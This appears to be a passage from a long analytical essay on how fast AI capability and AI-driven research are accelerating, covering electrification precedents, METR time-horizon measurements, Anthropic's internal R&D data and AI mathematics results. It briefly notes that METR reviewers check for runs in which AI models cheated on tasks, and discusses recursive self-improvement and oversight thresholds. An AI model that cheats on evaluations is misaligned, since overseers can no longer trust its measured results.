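1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They gave each group of machines a shorter shaft with its own motor.
3. They put a motor on every machine and got rid of the shafts.

Only the last step let them rearrange the factory. They could now place machines in the order the work was done, in a light single-storey building, and workers could shut down one section without stopping the rest.

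The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* puts electricity's share of mechanical power in American factories at under 5 percent in 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts it at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. In the following decade it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

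Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Power from the grid became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also give weight to an unrelated change, the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped raise industrial wages by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices. So the length of the delay depended on particular American conditions as well as the time firms needed to learn.

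Manufacturing workers in the 1920s lived through quite an abrupt change, though this case is usually cited as evidence for gradual change. Their output per hour rose by 72 percent in ten years, after rising by only 12 percent in the previous ten. The jump was barely visible in national output, which by Devine's figures grew by 60 percent in the decade after 1900 and by 33 percent in the decade after 1920, though the second period ends in the first year of the Depression.

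### How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI needs no new building, and it spread faster at first than the internet or the personal computer did. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reports that the internet had reached 20 percent of Americans after two years, about half the share that generative AI reached in the same time. By August 2026, 61 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which combines nine national surveys. Generative AI has spread at work about three times as fast as personal computers did.

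Such comparisons of adoption speed depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* starts from the first mass-market version, which for computers is the IBM PC. ChatGPT reached people who already had a computer or phone and an internet connection, so those earlier technologies account for part of its speed. This hardly matters for a forecast, because the next AI system will reach the same people in the same way.

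Use of generative AI is still light. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that nearly 90 percent of users turn to it every week, but only a quarter do so every day. In the Harvard surveys, 41 percent of workers use it in their jobs. That use takes up 5.3 percent of all working hours and saves about 2.1 percent of working time. The 5.3 percent share is already above the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024.

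Electric motors took 17 years to approach 5 percent of factory power, while generative AI passed 5 percent of working hours in under four years. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast makes a forty-year wait for AI look unlikely. A shorter delay of the same kind is still possible. Many firms that give staff a chatbot but leave the work organised as before are still at the first of the three steps.

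### Which precedent to use

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the computer engineer Makrehchi (2025) argues against choosing a single precedent. He compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the industrial revolution for its effect on work, and with earlier waves of computing for its continuity. He adds that no past transition was a complete break, because societies eventually absorbed each one into new laws and institutions. His examples include writing, the Black Death and the exchange of crops, animals and diseases after 1492. Whether the last of these was a complete break depends on whose history one tells. States and markets adjusted to it, but most of the people living in the Americas at the time died before they could adapt.

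The forecast depends largely on which precedent is used. If AI is like electricity, its main effects will come decades after its invention and will appear in particular industries before they show up much in national statistics. If the delay is as long as it was in American factories, counting from ChatGPT's release, the surge in productivity would come near 2060.

A single well-funded, secret project developed nuclear weapons and changed the balance of power within a few years, while economic growth and most people's daily routines carried on much as before. If AI follows the same pattern, the danger could come well before any economic transformation, as in Kokotajlo's scenarios.

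The shift to farming is the best historical support for a fast takeoff in output. That shift took thousands of years, so it supports a sudden break only if one scales it to the speed of a modern economy, as Hanson does.

Each precedent had its own limit on speed. Electrification took time because factory owners had to replace buildings and reorganise work. The atomic bomb needed scientists, money and enriched material, but not millions of customers changing their habits. Farming raised growth because more food supported more people, who could then farm more land. AI would resemble farming if AI systems could produce more AI systems and the machines they need with little human labour, and it would resemble electrification if people still had to do most of the redesigning. No earlier technology could help install itself, so history contains no direct test of which comparison is right.

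## Tests of how fast AI capability is growing

AI could help to install and redesign itself only if it can finish long tasks without help. METR, a testing organisation, tries to measure how long those tasks can be. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The AI usually works several times faster than the human. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI may spend only twenty minutes on one.

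METR gets its human times by paying programmers, machine learning specialists and security professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then averaging the successful attempts. These people have about five years' experience and get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI gets six tries at every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated.

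METR then fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitted success rate on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

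METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon from the same curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR (2026) acknowledges, this means an AI's 80 percent horizon can fall because the AI got better at hard tasks. The 50 percent figure also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

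### The trend

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster, partly because of the new mix of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made growth between those models look faster.

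In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as first published | About 7 months | 3.3x | 11x |
| Since 2019, January 2026 revision | 196 days | 3.6x | 13x |
| Since 2023, January 2026 revision | 131 days | 6.9x | 48x |
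| Since 2024, January 2026 revision | 89 days | 17x | About 300x |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10x | About 100x |

An AI that can do one-hour tasks today would reach 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in about three years at the original rate and about 19 months at the latest one. Both estimates assume that growth stays exponential. METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the January data about equally well, and their forecasts differ greatly. The data are good evidence that growth has been fast for several years, but much weaker evidence about whether it will speed up, hold steady or level off.

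### How far to trust the numbers

METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough to test new models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Two months after that release, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR could say only that the new model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the latest doubling time, it would take almost ten months to get from the low end of that interval to the high end.

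METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks, but its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

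*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter by rerunning the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried and tasks with guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

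The two results are consistent because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate. At the latest rate, even the factor of 2.3 would shift the date AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time.

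Nguyen and Fithian argue that equal multiples on METR's chart aren't equally hard to achieve. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

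They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's general ability on these tasks, without converting it into human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's chart. So the chart seems to track ability well even where the labels in minutes mislead. The problem with the labels matters more for predicting future growth, because nobody knows how difficulty changes among tasks that take people weeks or months. If difficulty barely rises with length in that range, a small improvement in AI would produce a huge jump in the horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI kept getting better.

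### Smooth progress or jumps

For a while, AI progress looked smooth. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by the summer. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, and there were no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up training.

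Time horizons cover mostly software work, so a jump elsewhere might not appear in them. The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, but each benchmark is informative only for a short time because it can't distinguish between models that all score zero or all score 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several benchmarks to connect the easy ones to the hard ones. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work, but the index can still distinguish between models when a single benchmark no longer can.

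Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal tests. On that version, Anthropic's models gained 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Over the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the rate was 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The claim of eight months' progress in two comes from this comparison.

The size of the jump depends on the comparison, though. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months early. By this measure, seven months of progress took two months. If the comparison instead splits at Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, growth after that point was less than twice as fast as before.

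A single model is also weak evidence of a new trend. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it was only one point above the old trend line. One explanation is that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model. A company that moves up a size gets one large gain, while its smaller models keep improving at the earlier rate. Anthropic credited the jump to human research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR has since estimated that capability at Anthropic has advanced at about twice its earlier rate since October 2025, but that period includes the Mythos jump.

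A jump of about five months in AI capability can happen with little public warning. The sort of break that Yudkowsky expects would take several such jumps in quick succession.

### What the loss curves add

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly they predict it, and companies often convert this loss into perplexity. A model that always gives the right next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Companies rarely publish these figures, which reveal much about the quality of their data and methods.

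On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss, a measure of prediction error, of his company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's curve. Loss falls over time at both companies, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

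*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much this matters. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points, roughly a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's earlier models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. Anyone who tracked only loss to spot a sudden break would have missed most of what reinforcement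 learning added.

Ability on a particular task can also change abruptly while the underlying abilities improve smoothly. If a job takes 200 actions and a single mistake ruins it, an AI that makes a mistake in 1 percent of its actions finishes the job 13 percent of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 37 percent, and halving it again raises it to 61 percent. Real systems can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the change may be less sharp. The possibility of such abrupt changes is why Gwern thought that no one could forecast from a model's prediction error when it would become useful.

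METR's curve gives an idea of how long such a change takes. With β at 1, success on a given task rises from 20 to 80 percent as the horizon doubles four times, from a quarter of the task's length to four times its length. That would take 28 months at the doubling time METR first published and a little over 14 at the latest one. At the latest rate, a person whose job consisted of tasks like METR's would have about a year between AI that usually fails at them and AI that usually succeeds. This would be a short run-up, and the person would notice it only by trying the AI repeatedly.

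### Judgment without quick feedback

The fastest measured progress is in work where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and none on a fourth, though the fourth had too little early data to detect one reliably. Reinforcement learning works well on problems like these because the reward is easy to compute. AI has since proved major theorems, and proofs are among the easiest kinds of difficult work to check. The choice of a research direction is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether it was good, and people may still disagree.

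METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The design task is hard, and many human researchers' ideas fail too. But the same models finish software tasks that would take an engineer days, so the gap between the two kinds of work is wide.

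This weakness matters for a takeoff driven by AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI can't replace human researchers until its research taste matches theirs. If that taste stays poor, AI would only speed up the experiments that people choose, and progress would still depend on human judgment. But METR's two tasks are a loose guide to research taste. A model could be bad at designing tests of AI and still be good at predicting which change to a training run will lower the loss, since feedback on those predictions arrives in days. Tests of that narrower judgment would be better evidence about takeoff than tests of philosophy.

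### Why daily life can lag behind the tests

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. METR rates them on sixteen kinds of messiness, and Tadepalli reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. A contractor who has never seen the project can do the tasks from written instructions, whereas an employee relies on old conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of who needs what. When METR had people judge the AI's work as a whole, instead of scoring it with a program, performance dropped substantially.

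Horizons on real work may be far shorter than those extrapolated from the capabilities index. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the extrapolated horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model available in September was almost 27 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

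Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which isn't a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If the gap stays constant, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, a delay of only about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish that, but if the gap keeps widening, the familiar charts will increasingly overstate how soon AI can do whole jobs.

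Succeeding half the time is also not good enough for most purposes. If METR's curve held at the extremes, with β at 1, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. A programmer can run faulty code and ask for another attempt, but a pharmacist who gets a wrong dose one time in five will stop using the tool, and patients will not benefit from its long time horizon.

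The tests also miss some of the most capable systems. METR publishes an estimate only after a model becomes public, and it skips some public models. Anthropic had not released the last three models on its new curve, which date from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. Outsiders learned of that lead from a chart some weeks after the model existed, and could not try the model themselves.

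## Evidence from inside AI companies

If AI speeds up AI research before other work, the first jobs to change will be those of researchers at a handful of companies. Those companies' records could then show the start of a sudden break well before the public noticed, but the companies decide which records to publish.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit share before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily amount per engineer had stayed level for the company's first four years.

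Anthropic also tests every new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating 52x as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

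Code volume can also overstate productivity, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly does. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic classes this as work that wouldn't have been done without Claude, so it didn't save anyone four years. The extra code also needs checking, and human review has become a bottleneck.

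METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code of the same quality. Output more than doubles in all of his models, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple version, code and everything else a researcher does matter equally, and more of one partly makes up for less of the other. Output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

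The answer changes if every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. If researchers used to split their time equally between coding and thinking, even instant coding could at most double their research, which would take only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of the extra code added nothing to research. One reply to Kwa describes a similar pattern, in which people test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

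Anthropic tested Claude agents on research by giving them an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

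In another test, this one of judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, and asked models what they would do next. A copy of Claude that knew how each session had ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's judgment is improving on this measure, but the results give no reason to think it is better than the researchers'.

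### How much of the research AI leads

In September Anthropic added three measures covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to follow the pace of development.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the research measure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from below 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general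 instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The rise in six months is striking, even allowing for possible bias from Claude grading Claude. Its effect on speed is harder to judge. If that 26 percent became instant and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of only 1.35x. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

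Anthropic measured how its computing power was split between AI development and safety research during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power, so safety research's share doesn't represent the total effort. A single week of data also can't show whether the company is moving chips towards research as AI takes over more of that research. METR had planned to check the split, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

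### Trials and surveys of AI help

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial is a bad guide to AI's usefulness now because it used tools from early 2025 and the developers were working on large projects they already knew well, where an AI's lack of context about the project is the greatest disadvantage. The error in the developers' own estimates is more worrying, since nearly all later evidence from inside companies includes self-reports.

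A later METR trial found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. By then, some developers refused to take part or held back particular tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its results are likely too low.

Surveys give much higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if the gain were literally fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

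METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

In its own survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked participants how much AI had increased the value of their work and, separately, their speed. The median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question, and 3 times for speed. The two can differ because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes those tasks quick. Respondents thought AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the developers in METR's trial.

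| Evidence | Result | What it measures | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 0.84x | Speed on assigned tasks | Too low for current AI |
| METR's later trial | 1.04x to 1.2x | Speed on assigned tasks | Too low, because keen users stayed out |
| METR's 2026 survey | 1.4x to 2x | Value of people's own work | Probably too high |
| METR's 2026 survey | 3x | Speed of people's own work | Too high as a measure of value |
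| Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 4x | People's own output | Too high |
| Anthropic's code count | 8x | Code merged per engineer | Too high as a measure of research |

Even inflated self-reports could reveal a trend if people always exaggerated by the same factor. The LessWrong user wunan cites a median of 2x among heavy users at Anthropic, from before the 4x poll. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that informal polls on the company's Slack averaged 12x by October. But Anthropic asked different groups in different ways, and the Slack polls counted emoji reactions.

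### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its AI.

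METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses put the speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

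When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If Anthropic had a slow spell before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like acceleration.

Part of the rise could also be a single jump that came with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz accepts that explanation as plausible for someone who saw only the public models, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, which would still be a substantial acceleration.

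METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

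METR also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

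If AI doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour.

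Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She finds this surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report.

The match is weak support, because small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. If AI had raised overall progress by a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same steps would give only about 2.6 times the labour. A factor of 3 would give 25 times. An uplift of 2.6x would be consistent with Kwa's calculation and Redwood Research's doubts about 4x. An uplift of 10x would mean that people at Anthropic were doing almost two weeks' work every day. It would then be hard to explain why METR measured so little uplift in its trials, even allowing for the older AI and the enthusiasts who did not take part.

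### What the company knew and what the public saw

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which bear directly on whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

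METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that AI companies have been the main source of information about their own technology, so even a heavily redacted outside study adds something.

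In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators.

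The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

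Sceptics see a commercial motive behind Anthropic's warnings. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the June figures appeared days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described a "hype train" of companies talking about recursive self-improvement. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said more AI-written code made the technology helpful rather than "a great leap".

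Giansiracusa is right about the code count, but he and Riedl spoke five months before METR's assessment, which relies on the models' results instead. The hype explanation also fits badly with the August report, in which Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. A company can gain from seeming powerful to investors and from staying below its own safety threshold, so not all its incentives encourage exaggeration.

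Revenue is one of the few measures outsiders can follow without a company's permission, but it can mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth could have sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company grew faster than before.

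### A better tool or a feedback loop

A better tool raises the pace of research once, while a feedback loop keeps raising it. Either could have doubled Anthropic's pace in 2026.

A second year at the doubled pace would not settle whether better software can sustain the loop by itself. Cotra points out that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold that pace. But Anthropic could get some of that growth by buying chips to run more copies of Claude.

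The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising over several generations of models while chips and staff grew no faster than before. If Anthropic made four years of progress, at the old rate, between October 2026 and October 2027, that would be well outside METR's interval for the previous year. A rise from 1.9 to 2.5 would be inside it, so the index alone could not show that anything had changed. The index also becomes less reliable as models approach perfect scores on the tests it uses.

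An AI company could learn more by randomly assigning some research projects to its newest internal model and others to one fixed older model, then measuring how quickly each group cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Repeating this with every new model would show how fast AI's contribution was growing. If the advantage over the old model levelled off, AI would look like a very good tool. If the advantage kept growing fast enough for overall progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have begun. The groups would have to keep their discoveries from each other for a while, and the company would have to slow down some of its research.

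## Fields that AI has already changed

In a few fields outside the AI companies, AI now does work that used to take experts years. Research mathematics has changed most, and forecasting contests and the hobby of rebuilding video games have changed almost as quickly. In recorded music, by contrast, AI makes a huge number of tracks that hardly anyone plays.

### Fourteen months in mathematics

In November 2024, Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems designed to stay difficult for AI longer than earlier tests had. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent. Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder tier of 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdocs who had condensed weeks of research into questions with computer-checkable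 answers. The best score was about 5 percent, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

The two scores come from slightly different tests because Epoch found errors in the problems, corrected 12 and removed 7. A faulty question can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the rise. But they affected at most 38 percent of the questions, and scores on the corrected set still rose from 83.0 to 90.2 to 97.6 percent across three OpenAI and Anthropic models.

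Experts' descriptions of AI changed just as fast. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found no single world-beating result, though some AI discoveries matched those in professional journals.

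On 20 May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. OpenAI released ten more results on 1 August, and in September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

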